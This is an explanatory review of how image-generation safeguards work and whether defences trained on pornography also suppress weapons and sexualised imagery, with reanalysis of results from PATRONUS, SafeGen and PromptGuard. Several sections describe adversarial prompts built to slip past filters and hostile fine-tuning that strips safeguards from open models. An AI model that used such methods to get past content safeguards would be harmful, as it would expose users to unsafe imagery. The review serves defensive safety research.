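# Do image-generation safeguards trained on pornography also stop weapons and sexualised imagery?

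## What counts as unsafe, and how is it kept out of generated images?

A text-to-image model is a program that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Midjourney and OpenAI's DALL-E are commercial examples. Much of the safety research uses Stable Diffusion because its makers published its weights, the learned numbers that determine what it draws, so anyone can download and alter them. Such models learn from pictures and captions scraped from the web. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) report in *Safe Latent Diffusion* that Stable Diffusion was trained on over 2.32 billion captioned images and that its makers did not remove those already flagged as inappropriate. As a result, the model learned to draw pornography and gore.

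Researchers and companies add safeguards to keep such pictures from users. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *OPSD-Erase*, call sexual content the most widely studied unsafe concept in the field. A user of a model whose safeguard reliably stops pornography might still ask for a man aiming a pistol at the viewer, or for a portrait of a woman in lingerie, posed to arouse but with nothing exposed. Whether the safeguard affects either picture depends partly on where in the model it acts and partly on what its builders counted as unsafe when they trained it.

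### How a prompt becomes a picture

Stable Diffusion and similar models generate images in three stages (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025, *PATRONUS*). A text encoder converts the prompt into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its meaning. A denoising network then starts from random noise and removes the noise over about fifty steps to produce a latent, a compressed version of an image. A decoder expands the latent into full-resolution pixels.

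The denoising network does most of the work. It learns by example, as Gu (2024), in *A Survey on Responsible Generative AI*, explains: the trainer adds random noise to a real image, the network predicts that noise, and training shrinks the gap between the prediction and the truth. To make a new picture, the network begins with pure noise and removes a little of what it predicts at each step. The prompt's embeddings go into every prediction, which is how the words steer the result. In practice the model makes two predictions per step, one with the prompt and one without, and exaggerates the difference:

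noise to remove = ε(no prompt) + s × [ε(prompt) − ε(no prompt)]

Here ε is the network's prediction, and s, a number up to about 20, sets how closely the picture follows the words. This is called classifier-free guidance. Some newer models, such as Z-Image, predict a direction of travel instead of noise. Zheng and colleagues point out that these models also generate images by repeating a learned step, so a defence can intervene at the same points.

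### Where the defences act

Unsafe content can be filtered out as early as the training data. The makers of Stable Diffusion 2 removed sexual and nude images before training the denoising network, but Schramowski and colleagues observe that the data used for the pre-trained text encoder was not filtered this way.

Concept erasure changes the weights of a finished model so that it no longer draws a named concept. ESD, a 2023 method that many later papers use for comparison, retrains the layers through which the prompt steers the denoising network, until the word "nudity" has the same effect as an empty prompt. Zheng and colleagues train the model on its intermediate generation steps. A trainable copy of the model starts generating an image from a prompt with an unsafe subject. At each partly denoised latent, a frozen copy of the original model predicts the next step for the same prompt with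 a safe subject substituted, and training moves the trainable copy towards that prediction. They also train on ordinary prompts in the same way, without the substitution, to preserve the model's other behaviour.

Erasure can work without relying on words. *SafeGen* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) targets only sexually explicit content and corrupts the network's visual representation of it, whatever the prompt. PATRONUS also alters the decoder, training it to return an almost empty image when it receives the latent of an unsafe one.

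Safety guidance leaves the weights alone and turns classifier-free guidance round. At each step Schramowski and colleagues make a third prediction, from a text S that lists unsafe things, and subtract its pull:

noise to remove = ε(no prompt) + s × [ε(prompt) − ε(no prompt) − γ], with γ = μ × [ε(S) − ε(no prompt)]

The factor μ is zero except in those parts of the latent where the prompt would lead towards the listed concepts, so a harmless picture should change little. The full method also waits a few steps before it intervenes, and builds up momentum where the correction keeps pointing in the same direction. The operator can choose the strength of the correction. The team saw bikinis appear on nude figures at the medium setting, and something more like a dress at stronger settings. The same defence can therefore stop explicit imagery and still produce sexualised imagery, depending on the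 strength chosen.

A learned prompt suffix also leaves the model's weights unchanged. *PromptGuard* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) appends an invisible pseudo-word to every prompt. No dictionary word would work, so the method searches for the best embedding directly. Each unsafe training prompt comes with two pictures: the unsafe one the model generated and an edited version without the offending part. For sexual images, the editing instruction is "Fully dressed person, safe for work." The search favours embeddings that bring the model's predictions closer to the edited picture and further from the original. Training also includes benign prompts with their own pictures, which keeps the suffix from spoiling ordinary requests.

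According to *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026), products mostly rely on filters, which are classifiers that check the prompt before generation or the image after it. Prompt filters can miss prompts that look harmless but produce inappropriate images. When Schramowski and colleagues collected prompts that tend to yield such images, a standard toxicity checker flagged only 1.5 per cent of the prompts as toxic, but 39 per cent of the images were inappropriate. An output filter does not depend on the prompt's wording, but it can only block what its detector recognises, and detectors tend to be better at recognising nudity than weapons. Anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can also delete the filters or switch off the guidance, which is why Zheng and colleagues prefer to change the model's weights.

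Where a defence sits in the image generator also determines how unsafe categories are specified. Safety guidance uses a phrase for each category, so adding weapons takes one more word in the list. The PATRONUS decoder is trained on a set of images for each category, so adding weapons takes a new set and another round of training.

### What the datasets count as unsafe

The test set that appears most often in this literature is Inappropriate Image Prompts, or I2P, which Schramowski and colleagues released alongside their guidance method. It holds 4,703 prompts in seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. The team collected them by typing 26 keywords and phrases into Lexica, a searchable archive of pictures that people had made with Stable Diffusion, and taking the prompts behind the top 250 results for each. Lexica matches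 searches against the pictures rather than their prompts, so many of the prompts look innocent. One entry in *i2p adversarial split*, a subset that a user posted on the data-sharing site Hugging Face, describes a sad prisoner holding an iPad in a gloomy cell and is labelled "illegal activity" and "self-harm".

The supplement to *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023) lists the search terms. Those for violence include "humiliation" and "suffering", and those for illegal activity include "theft", "vandalism" and "drug use". No term names weapons, so a gun gets into I2P only if it appears in a picture that matched another term. Yet the same team included "weapons" in the list of unsafe things it gave to its guidance method, so I2P barely tests a category that the method explicitly covers.

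Yuan and colleagues found I2P's labels unreliable, so they used a language model to re-sort its prompts into violent, disturbing and political. They took prompts for a fourth category, sexual, from elsewhere because they thought I2P's were too poor. Their "violent" category covers blood, fighting, burning and hanging, as well as weapons and wars. *PromptSafe* (2025) reports its results under the same four headings. Because "violent" combines weapons with a great deal of gore, readers cannot tell from a single figure for that category which of the two a defence stopped.

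Image collections use different categories from prompt collections. *NSFW Data Scraper* (NSFW means "not safe for work"), by the programmer alex000kim, provides scripts that download pictures in five "loosely defined" classes: porn, hentai (including pornographic drawings), sexy, neutral and drawings. The "sexy" class is the closest to sexualised imagery, but its description mentions nude photos as well as bikinis. It therefore mixes nudity with clothed sexualised imagery, and researchers disagree about where the line between the two falls.

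| Scheme | Where a picture of a gun falls | Where a clothed but sexualised portrait falls |
|---|---|---|
| I2P, seven categories (Schramowski and colleagues) | No category of its own; at most violence, harassment or illegal activity | "Sexual" by its search terms, but the nudity check counts only exposed genitalia |
| PromptGuard, four categories (Yuan and colleagues) | Violent | Unclear; the definition of "sexual" requires explicitness but mentions sexual poses |
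| NSFW image classes (alex000kim) | None, unless "neutral" | Sexy, together with nudes |

Studies define even the word "sexual" differently. The definition used by Yuan and colleagues lists breasts, so it covers a request for a topless portrait. The resulting picture would still pass the nudity check used by Schramowski and colleagues, who deliberately let provocative images through.

Pornography can mostly be recognised from what an image shows, but whether a picture of a weapon is unsafe depends more on its context. Film posters, museum catalogues, hunting magazines and war reporting all show pistols lawfully, and the gun in an advertisement for a shooting club may look exactly like the gun in a threat. A defence that erases guns loses all the lawful pictures too. One that tries to spare them has to consider who is holding the gun, where it points and what the picture is for, and the purpose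 is often not visible in the image. The difference is one of degree, since art museums and medical textbooks are full of nudes, and Schramowski and colleagues note that nudity in an oil painting may suit an adult artist but not a child. Still, a company would upset fewer customers by banning exposed genitals than by banning every gun, sword and kitchen knife.

### Why pornography became the default

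Researchers need examples of what a defence should stop, and large collections of pornographic images were already available, which explains much of the reliance on pornography. In January 2019 the technology site Synced (2019) reported that the NSFW Data Scraper had yielded over 220,000 images. A month later Synced (2019) described a second collection, a list of 1,589,331 links in 159 categories that yielded about 1.3 million images after cleaning. SafeGen's roughly 56,000 training instances of sexual exposure came from that second list. Li and colleagues trained PATRONUS on about 50,000 images from the "porn" class of a collection with the same classes as the NSFW Data Scraper's.

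Tests for sexual content were also already available. I2P contains 931 sexual prompts, by the count in *PATRONUS*, which is a fifth of the set. Many studies use only those, so a study described as "tested on I2P" may have left out the other four fifths, including everything on violence. Scoring is also easy, because NudeNet, a free detector, finds exposed body parts in an image without human review. *Detect-and-Guide* (2025) shows the usual combination, with sexual content as the concept to remove, I2P's sexual prompts as the test and NudeNet for scoring. Such a study is acceptable as a study of nudity.

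The emphasis on pornography is reasonable because pornography is a large part of the real misuse. Zheng and colleagues cite a count by Wei and Tyson on the art site Pixiv, where the monthly share of restricted adult works rose from about 20 per cent to over 30 per cent after AI generation became available. Papers on the subject routinely open with the Internet Watch Foundation's finding that offenders circulate AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. But the emphasis has left much less evidence about the other categories, and Li and colleagues complain in *PATRONUS* that existing work often covers only pornography.

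### Transfer, retraining and joint training

A paper can report success in preventing images of weapons or violence after several different kinds of experiment, but only one kind directly tests whether a safeguard trained on pornography also works on other unsafe content.

A transfer test checks whether a defence trained on one category of unsafe image also works on another, without further training. Yuan and colleagues tested their suffixes this way. The undefended model produced unsafe images for 30 per cent of their violent prompts. With a suffix trained only on sexual images, the figure fell to 15 per cent.

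Per-category retraining means running the same method again on data from a new category. Li and colleagues, for example, trained PATRONUS on pictures of weapons to find out whether it could handle them. If the retrained version rejects weapons, anyone willing to collect the pictures can reuse the method. The test doesn't show how the version trained on pornography would handle weapons.

Joint training puts several categories into one defence from the start. The guidance text of Schramowski and colleagues is a simple case, though it involves no training in the strict sense. Its 20 terms, which run from "hate" to "cruelty", include both "nudity" and "weapons". If such a defence suppresses guns, the obvious explanation is that its designers listed them. Testing for transfer would mean deleting every term except the sexual ones and then requesting a gun. *When Safety Collides* (2026) notes that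 guidance methods usually either handle a single category or combine the keywords of several without considering how the categories interact. PromptGuard's final version also covers several categories at once, since it adds four separately trained suffixes to every prompt.

These designs differ in the data used to develop the defence before the test. Papers' labels are little help in telling them apart, because "generalises across categories" can describe any of them.

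### Counting unsafe images

The usual measure is the unsafe ratio, the share of test prompts whose images a detector or a human judge finds unsafe. Papers also use "unsafe rate", "harmful rate" or "attack success rate", and these terms sometimes refer to different calculations. Zheng and colleagues count each image separately. For one measure in *PATRONUS*, Li and colleagues generate five images per prompt and count the attack as successful if at least one is unsafe. If every image independently had a one-in-five chance of being unsafe, the first method would give 20 per cent and the second 67 per cent.

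Figures from different studies are therefore rarely comparable. Even within *OPSD-Erase*, undefended Stable Diffusion 1.4 scores 34.69 per cent for sexual content on I2P in one comparison and 54.5 per cent in another, because the two comparisons follow different earlier protocols. Low figures are also hard to interpret because detectors raise false alarms. With guidance at full strength, Schramowski and colleagues' detectors still flagged 9 per cent of images, but they estimated the false-alarm rate at about the same level, so most of the flagged images may have been harmless.

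A low unsafe ratio can also come from a broken model, since a generator that returns only grey fog never draws anything unsafe. Zheng and colleagues saw a similar problem when they applied an ESD-style method to Z-Image for all seven I2P categories at once. The unsafe ratio fell from 12.2 to 1.3 per cent, but the score on GenEval, which tests whether images match their prompts, fell from 61 to 14. Serious studies therefore report the quality of harmless images alongside the unsafe ratio.

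For transfer the unsafe ratio is not enough, because it does not show how much protection was there to be had. A more telling figure is the share of protection retained, which sets the mismatched defence against one trained for the category in question:

share retained = (undefended ratio − ratio with the mismatched defence) ÷ (undefended ratio − ratio with the matching defence)

Suppose, as an invented example, that an undefended model produces unsafe images for 40 per cent of weapon prompts. A defence trained on weapons lowers this to 10 per cent, and one trained on pornography lowers it to 34 per cent. The reductions are 30 and 6 percentage points, so the pornography defence retains 6 ÷ 30, or 20 per cent, of the weapons defence's protection. This share would be zero if the pornography defence had no effect, and negative if it led to more unsafe images.

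The retained share is reliable only if the matching defence, whose effect is the denominator, works well. If the defence trained on weapons worked poorly and lowered the rate only to 34 per cent, the same 6-point fall from the mismatched defence would count as 100 per cent retained, although the model would still draw almost as many guns as before. The share can also exceed 100 per cent when the mismatched defence beats the matching one, which may reflect bad training data for the matching defence more than any particular strength in the mismatched one.

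## Has a pornography defence been shown to work on weapons and sexualised images?

Li and colleagues applied PATRONUS, the defence that alters a model's decoder, to pornography, weapons and the "sexy" class of pictures, and concluded that it copes with all three. But they appear to have retrained it for each category, which does not test whether a defence trained only on pornography also works on the other two. They also counted unsafe images only for pornography; for weapons and "sexy" pictures, they measured how badly the decoder reconstructs a picture.

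### Training a decoder to refuse

PATRONUS is a defence against white-box adversaries, users who hold the model's weights and can change them. It builds the output filter into the decoder because such users could delete a separate filter, but the model can't produce pictures without its decoder.

Stable Diffusion's decoder has a partner, the encoder, which compresses a real picture into a latent. The decoder's ordinary job is to restore the picture from that latent. Li and colleagues continue its training with two opposite goals: to restore benign pictures as before, and to return a blank when the latent comes from an unsafe picture. In simplified form, training minimises

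α × difference[D(E(benign)), benign] + β × difference[V(D(E(unsafe))), V(blank)]

Here E is the encoder, D is the decoder, α and β set the balance between the two goals, and V is an existing image-recognition network. The decoder does not have to turn every pixel to zero, as long as V extracts much the same features from its output as from a blank picture. This looser requirement does less damage to the decoding of ordinary pictures.

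The latents that the denoising network produces from prompts differ somewhat from those the encoder makes from photographs, so a decoder that blocks the encoder's latents might still let the network's through. The team therefore uses a captioning model to describe each training picture, gives the captions to the denoising network as prompts, and trains the decoder on the resulting latents too. For benign latents, the decoder has to match the original decoder's output.

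The PATRONUS decoder doesn't receive the prompt, so a user gains little by disguising a request in innocent words. But what it blocks still depends on the subjects of the images used as unsafe examples in training, which by default came from the "porn" class. The decoder's benign examples came from ImageNet, a standard research collection whose thousand object classes include revolvers, assault rifles and bikinis. The default decoder was therefore trained to reproduce guns faithfully while blanking pornography. It would probably still draw guns, though Li and colleagues report no test of this.

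The method also assumes that benign and unsafe pictures form clearly distinguishable groups. This is plausible for pornography and ImageNet pictures, but much less so for weapons, where whether a picture is unsafe often depends on context.

### Making the refusal hard to undo

Someone with the model's weights can try to reverse a defence by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on pictures they choose. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning* that leading methods largely lose their effect after fine-tuning. According to *SPQR* (2025), a benchmark for this problem, many current defences degrade substantially even when a well-meaning user fine-tunes the model on harmless data, such as classical sculpture or beach photography.

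The second stage of PATRONUS rehearses the attack. A simulated attacker takes a copy of the defended decoder and trains it for 20 steps to draw unsafe pictures again, with settings picked at random so that the defence does not adapt to a single style of attack. The team then checks the attacked copy on another batch of unsafe pictures, measures how far its output is from blank, and adjusts the original decoder to shrink that distance. They discard the copy and start again, 1,500 times by default. In symbols, the defender looks for weights w that minimise

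difference[D with weights w\*, applied to unsafe latents; blank]

where w\* stands for the weights after the attacker has finished with w.

Li and colleagues first wrote the contest as a min-max optimisation, in which the attacker minimised the error on unsafe images and the defender maximised whatever error remained. That version was hard to train, so they gave the defender a more definite target, a blank output. A second term penalised damage to benign images, and an automatic procedure rebalanced the two terms at every step. They trained the denoising network in a similar way, starting from a version already trained to predict zero noise for unsafe images.

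### The results on sexual prompts

The evidence is good for pornography. The main tests used I2P's sexual prompts and two collections of adversarial prompts, SneakyPrompt and MMA-Diffusion, which are worded to get past filters. Four people judged the images, and a prompt counted as a failure if any of its five images was unsafe.

Undefended Stable Diffusion 1.4 failed on 40 per cent of I2P prompts, and PATRONUS failed on 3 per cent. ESD, the concept-erasure method, failed on 9 per cent, and the strongest setting of safety guidance on 11 per cent. The gap was widest on MMA-Diffusion, where the undefended model failed on 85 per cent of prompts, ESD on 28 per cent and PATRONUS on 1 per cent. When PATRONUS refused a prompt, the image it returned was close to blank. Its images for the I2P prompts averaged 16 on CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches a text, and a plain black image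 would have scored 15.7. PATRONUS wrongly refused about 1 per cent of harmless prompts, and its image quality on them stayed close to the undefended model's.

The team then fine-tuned the defended models on a small set of explicit pictures. ESD failed almost at once and the team's own earlier defence, SafeGen, failed within about ten steps, while PATRONUS withstood 500. Li and colleagues concede that a more determined attacker can break PATRONUS, but estimate that this takes ten times the data and 25 times the computation needed to break the older defences.

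Every one of these results concerns sexual content. They support a strong claim about pornography and give no information about guns.

### The experiment on weapons and "sexy" pictures

Li and colleagues discuss other categories in one short passage near the end, where they write that they used the "sexy" class and a set of weapon pictures "as the image datasets to implement PATRONUS". This most likely means that they trained a new decoder for each category, using its images in place of the pornography.

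The word "implement" fits poorly with a reading in which the pornography-trained decoder stayed the same and only the attacker's pictures changed. It would also have been a remarkable finding if a decoder trained only on pornography had blanked pistols, and the team would very likely have reported it.

They say they also built new sets of unsafe prompts for the two categories, following I2P's method, but they report no unsafe ratio from those prompts. Their evidence is the decoder's loss, the average squared difference between an unsafe picture and the decoder's reconstruction of it. They measured this loss while an attacker who knew about the defence tried to remove it through further training. A high loss means the decoder still cannot reconstruct the picture, so the defence is still working. They put the loss for an ordinary, undefended decoder at around 0.003.

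| Pictures treated as unsafe | Loss at the first reading | Loss after 50 steps of hostile retraining | Final loss as a multiple of 0.003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porn | 0.1807 | 0.1549 | about 52 |
| Sexy | 0.0608 | 0.0385 | about 13 |
| Weapons | 0.0333 | 0.0285 | 9.5 |

The original table also has readings at steps 10 to 40. It gives the porn figure at step 30 as 0.02541, which would mean that the protection almost collapsed and then recovered. This is almost certainly a misprint for 0.2541, the value given for the same run in four of the team's other tables. That value also fits between the neighbouring readings of 0.3075 and 0.2033.

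All three final losses are well above 0.003, so Li and colleagues conclude that PATRONUS again achieves "the desired rejection of unsafe content and resistance to malicious fine-tuning". The defence looks weaker on weapons, where the multiple is less than a fifth of the one for pornography. Neither the conclusion nor this ranking is reliable, because the losses are a poor guide to what a user would see.

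### Why the losses settle so little

A loss is an average over the whole picture. If a pistol fills a twentieth of a photograph, a decoder could ruin everything else and record a high loss, yet still produce a perfect picture of the pistol. Guns also have simple, familiar outlines that stay recognisable through a good deal of blurring. For pornography, the team could compare losses with people's judgements of the images, and they report that even images with quite low losses were not usable. They publish no such judgements for weapons, so the loss at which a gun becomes recognisable is unknown.

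The attacker also didn't cause the weapon decoder's low figure. Its loss was only 0.0333 at the first reading, when the hostile training had barely begun. The ordinary loss of 0.003 suggests that pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white. If so, an all-black output could have a loss of 0.0333 only on very dark pictures, with a typical brightness of about 0.18, and a flat grey output only on pictures with little contrast. So the decoder may never have learned to blank weapons properly, and may have been returning damaged pictures instead.

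The order in the table may come from the benign training images, which were taken from ImageNet. Li and colleagues do not mention removing the guns from these images when they trained on weapons. If the guns stayed in, the decoder was trained both to restore rifles and to blank them. Bikinis would have caused a milder version of the same conflict for the "sexy" class, and there would have been hardly any conflict for explicit pornography. This explanation is a guess, but the team could test it by removing the gun and bikini classes from the benign images and training again.

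The multiple of 52 for pornography also overstates PATRONUS's protection, because it comes from a hostile run whose training algorithm, by the team's own account, failed to make progress. With a more effective algorithm, the loss on pornography fell to 0.0189 in the same 50 steps, about six times the ordinary figure. In PATRONUS's favour, the team judged that loss still too high for the model to produce unsafe images, and the final losses for weapons and "sexy" pictures are both higher. But the team reports only one run setting for each of those categories and does not say whether it was the weak one. If a stronger attack cut the weapons loss of 0.0285 in the same proportion as the pornography loss, it would fall to about 0.0035, barely distinguishable from that of an undefended decoder. The proportion might not carry over to weapons, but the estimate shows that a loss of 0.0285 is only a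 small margin above no protection.

The comparison across rows is shaky in any case. At step 50, the figures for pornography have a spread of about 0.07 and those for weapons less than 0.00001, which makes it doubtful that the three decoders faced comparable attacks. The attack on the two new categories also stopped at 50 steps, whereas PATRONUS withstood 500 in the main experiment on pornography.

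Li and colleagues give 0.003 as a typical loss for the ordinary decoder, not as a measurement for each category. Even an unmodified decoder reconstructs some pictures less accurately than others. Stability AI's *Improved Autoencoders*, a page of measurements for Stable Diffusion's decoder, gives an average reconstruction quality of 23.4 decibels on one collection of everyday photographs and 26.0 on a collection chosen for its looks. Those correspond to losses of roughly 0.0046 and 0.0025. The weapon decoder's loss, 9.5 times the baseline of 0.003, is about 6 times the first of these figures and about 11 times the second. If the weapon pictures were easier to reconstruct and the "sexy" ones harder, the order of the two categories would reverse. Li and colleagues include a line for the ordinary decoder in each category's chart, but they print no values for it.

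### What the added pictures contained

The weapon pictures come from "3clase", a collection that a user uploaded in 2022 to Roboflow Universe, a site where people share training data for computer vision. Much of that data is for object detection, the task of finding and labelling things in a picture. Li and colleagues do not say how many pictures they used or which weapons these showed. A picture can help a detector find a gun without anyone considering it unsafe, so a decoder trained to blank such pictures would, at best, learn to blank guns, including lawful ones. The weapon version's rate of wrongful refusals would show how often it blanks lawful pictures, but the 1 per cent rate that the team reports is for the version trained on pornography.

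The team does not identify the source of its "sexy" class. If the pictures came from the NSFW Data Scraper, they mixed nudes with clothed people. alex000kim warns users of the scraper that "the dataset is noisy", and Synced listed beach volleyball among the examples for the scraper's "sexy" class. If PATRONUS was trained on such a mixture, a high average loss could come mostly from the nudes, which resemble the pornography it already handled. The result would then be weak evidence of how PATRONUS handles a clothed but sexualised portrait, and PATRONUS might also generate sports photographs less well.

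The weapon and "sexy" figures also cover only the decoder. For sexual content, Li and colleagues separately attacked a model in which only the denoising network was still protected, assuming the attacker had already overcome the decoder's protection. They report no such test for the other two categories, and do not say whether they hardened the denoising network against weapons.

### How far the conclusion goes

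In the experiment, applying the PATRONUS method to a set of weapon pictures produced a decoder that reconstructs them several times worse than an ordinary decoder, and 50 steps of one kind of hostile training did not repair it. This gives a company that wants a weapons defence some reason to try the method. To show that PATRONUS rejects unsafe content in these categories, researchers would need to generate images from weapon prompts and count the unsafe ones. They would also need such a count for a mismatched defence to work out the share of protection it retains.

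The team did not test whether the defence transfers, though doing so would have taken little extra work. They already had the model trained on pornography, and they say they had written prompts for the other two categories. They needed only to run those prompts through that model and have their four judges look at the results, as other researchers have done with other defences.

Li and colleagues claim less in the version of the work that the IEEE Signal Processing Society listed in September 2026. In the October 2025 abstract, they claimed "holistic protection" against white-box adversaries. In the newer abstract, they claim improved resistance to the fine-tuning attacks "evaluated in this work", and say that the losses appear in the stress tests, separately from the success rates of 1 to 3 per cent. The newer abstract mentions neither weapons nor sexualised images.

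## What happens when a defence trained on one category is tested on another?

The transfer test is missing for PATRONUS, but researchers have run it on PromptGuard's learned suffixes and, less cleanly, on SafeGen. A PromptGuard suffix trained on sexual images makes violent images half as common, whereas SafeGen seems to leave them as common as before.

### How SafeGen works

Li and colleagues wanted SafeGen to stop pornography whatever words the user typed, so they left alone the layers that bring the prompt into the picture. The denoising network has two kinds of attention layer. Cross-attention layers combine the prompt's embeddings with the emerging image. Self-attention layers use only the image. They compare each patch of it with every other patch, and each patch then takes in information from those most relevant to it:

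output = softmax(QKᵀ ÷ √m) × V

SafeGen changes only the three weight matrices that turn the patches into queries Q, keys K and values V. The softmax function converts the match between a query and all the keys into proportions that add up to one, and m is a scaling number.

The training set is tiny: 100 triplets, each with a pornographic picture, a copy with a thick mosaic over the exposed areas, and an everyday photograph of people. The team adds the same noise to the pornographic picture and its mosaic copy, gives the network an empty prompt, and minimises (in simplified form)

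0.1 × difference[prediction for the noisy nude, noise + (nude − mosaic)] + 0.9 × difference[prediction for the noisy photograph, noise]

An ordinary network would predict only the noise, but this one also learns to predict the difference between the nude and its mosaic copy, so subtracting the prediction leaves the mosaic. The photographs keep it from blurring people in general. The self-attention layers take part in every prediction, with or without a prompt, so the defence applies to requests in disguised wording as well as crude ones.

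This works very well on pornography. With prompts based on real pornographic pictures, it cut the number of exposed body parts that NudeNet detected from 4,533 to 27. But Li and colleagues tested the suppression of unsafe images only on sexual prompts, and the training gives little reason to expect it to work on other categories. None of the triplets would teach the network to obscure a rifle, and nine tenths of the weight in the formula goes to drawing everyday photographs normally.

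### Two incompatible results for SafeGen

PromptGuard and PromptSafe later tested SafeGen, for comparison, on prompts from all four of their categories. The table gives the percentage of unsafe images.

| Test prompts | PromptGuard tests: no defence | PromptGuard tests: SafeGen | PromptSafe tests: no defence | PromptSafe tests: SafeGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 71.17 | 2.20 | 72.64 | 2.49 |
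| Violent | 30.00 | 30.83 | about 28.4 | 10.45 |
| Political | 36.17 | 33.00 | 32.84 | 32.34 |
| Disturbing | 19.50 | 20.33 | 18.91 | 8.46 |

In tests by Yuan and colleagues, SafeGen nearly eliminated sexual images but did little to reduce violent or disturbing ones. One detector flagged slightly more violent and disturbing images with SafeGen than without it, about five more of each if the team generated 600 images per category, as the rounding of the figures suggests. With a second detector, LlavaGuard, the share of violent images fell from 43.67 to 41.50 per cent and the share of disturbing ones from 16.17 to 11.67 per cent.

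These four figures would measure transfer if they came from a SafeGen trained only on sexual images, but the team's account of where they came from has changed. An earlier version of the paper attributed them to SafeGen's official weights, which were trained only on sexual images. In the later version, Yuan and colleagues say that they retrained SafeGen separately for violent, political and disturbing content to make the comparison fairer. If so, 30.83 per cent is the score of a SafeGen trained on violence, and the test shows that retraining failed but is not evidence about transfer. The earlier account fits the numbers better, since a model with no training on violence should score about the same as no defence. But retraining could also have failed, because SafeGen's mosaic tool covers exposed bodies and would have nothing to cover on a gun or a wound, so a version for violence would need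 another way to make its target pictures.

In the PromptSafe results, SafeGen cuts violent images by almost two thirds, which is harder to explain. Differences in the prompts or the detector are unlikely to be the reason, because the two teams' rates without a defence nearly match, as do their violence figures for PromptGuard (5.17 and about 6.5 per cent) and for the strong setting of safety guidance (13.83 and 13.43 per cent). Only the SafeGen figures differ widely, so the teams probably ran different versions of it.

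The running times suggest the same thing. Changing a model's weights should not slow it down, and Yuan and colleagues measured 1.41 seconds per image with SafeGen against 1.38 without. *PromptSafe* reports 3.27 seconds against 0.58, and ordinary images match their prompts noticeably less well with SafeGen. The PromptSafe team may have switched on safety guidance alongside SafeGen, a combination that Li and colleagues also tested. Guidance slows generation and is set to avoid violence, among other things. This is a guess, and it doesn't explain why political images hardly fell, since guidance alone reduced those to about 25 per cent in the same tests. Until someone reruns the official weights, SafeGen offers weak evidence that the defence does not transfer to violence, and the 10.45 per cent figure is not good evidence that it does.

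### PromptGuard's transfer matrix

The PromptGuard experiment is much better suited to the question. Yuan and colleagues trained a separate suffix for each of four categories, then tested each one alone on prompts from all four.

Training sets each unsafe picture against its safe edit and minimises (again simplified)

(1 − λ) × error on the safe picture − λ × error on the unsafe picture

The error is the difference between the noise the model predicts and the noise the team added to the picture. A higher λ puts more weight on raising the error for the unsafe picture and less on lowering it for the safe one.

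The table shows the percentage of images labelled unsafe by the Multi-headed Safety Classifier, which sorts images into safe and several unsafe classes. Columns show what the suffix was trained on, and rows show the test prompts. The undefended rates come from the team's main results.

| Test prompts | No suffix | Sexual suffix | Violent suffix | Political suffix | Disturbing suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
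| Sexual | 71.17 | 12.00 | 21.50 | 41.17 | 51.83 |
| Violent | 30.00 | 15.00 | 22.00 | 25.33 | 22.17 |
| Political | 36.17 | 33.17 | 30.33 | 12.50 | 35.17 |
| Disturbing | 19.50 | 11.83 | 11.50 | 14.83 | 11.00 |

Every mismatched suffix does better than no suffix, as Yuan and colleagues point out, although the disturbing suffix improves on political prompts by a single percentage point. Dividing each reduction by the reduction from the matching suffix gives the share of protection retained:

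| Test prompts | Sexual suffix | Violent suffix | Political suffix | Disturbing suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 100% | 84% | 51% | 33% |
| Violent | 188% | 100% | 58% | 98% |
| Political | 13% | 25% | 100% | 4% |
| Disturbing | 90% | 94% | 55% | 100% |

The suffix trained on sexual content also works well on violent and disturbing prompts, but hardly at all on political ones. If a company advertised it as protection against unsafe content in general, the claim would be partly true for gore and almost entirely false for political images.

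Transfer in the other direction is weaker. The violent suffix retains 84 per cent of the protection on sexual prompts but leaves 21.5 per cent of the images unsafe, nearly twice as many as the sexual suffix does. The disturbing suffix gives only a third of the available protection against sexual images and leaves more than half of them unsafe, whereas the sexual suffix gives most of the available protection against disturbing images. Safety guidance shows a similar asymmetry.

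Yuan and colleagues conclude that disturbing content is the easiest category for suffixes trained on other categories to cover, and political content the hardest. The conclusion about political content is well supported. The one about disturbing content depends partly on a low starting rate. Only 19.5 per cent of images from disturbing prompts were unsafe with no suffix, so even a weak suffix leaves a low figure. The violent and political suffixes each remove far more percentage points from sexual prompts than from disturbing ones.

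### Why the sexual suffix beats the violent one at violence

The 188 per cent is the strangest number in the matrix because the suffix trained on sexual images works better on violent prompts than the suffix trained on violence. It leaves 15 per cent of images unsafe, compared with 22 per cent.

Yuan and colleagues suggest that their violent training prompts differ from their violent test prompts, and they also say that the sexual suffix transfers well. A mismatch is plausible, because GPT-4o mini wrote almost half of the malicious prompts they collected for training, and the rest came from an earlier research collection and the NSFW Data Scraper. The violent test prompts came from I2P, a set of prompts written by real users of Stable Diffusion. But a mismatch would only explain why the violent suffix does badly, not why a suffix trained on naked people does well.

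The sexual and violent suffixes both had a λ of 0.4 and 1,000 training steps, so different training settings can't explain the result. Other comparisons in the matrix are harder to interpret, because the political suffix had a λ of 0.2, and the disturbing suffix had a λ of 0.5 and only 500 steps. A sexual suffix trained for 500 steps left 22.5 per cent of sexual images unsafe, compared with 12 per cent after 1,000 steps. Some of the disturbing suffix's poor performance on sexual prompts may therefore come from its shorter training.

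Luck may account for much of the seven-point gap. The team also trained suffixes at seven values of λ for each category, and the results varied erratically. For disturbing content, the unsafe ratio was 5 per cent at a λ of 0.5, 21 per cent at 0.6 (worse than with no suffix) and 3 per cent at 0.7. For violence, it was 22 per cent at 0.4, 25 per cent at 0.5 and 13.5 per cent at 0.6. Because a small change in λ can move the result by more than ten points, a seven-point difference between two suffixes is weak evidence that the model learns more from one category than from another.

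The violent suffix with a λ of 0.6 is slightly better than the sexual suffix on violent prompts. With that one as the matching defence, the sexual suffix retains 91 per cent of the protection on those prompts instead of 188. Using the best reported suffix for each of the other categories lowers the share from 90 per cent to 46 for disturbing prompts and from 13 to 10 for political prompts. These lower figures are somewhat unfair to the sexual suffix, because they compare it, at a middling λ, with the best of seven attempts at each of the others. The more useful finding is that the sexual suffix removes about half of the violent images, whichever suffix it is compared with.

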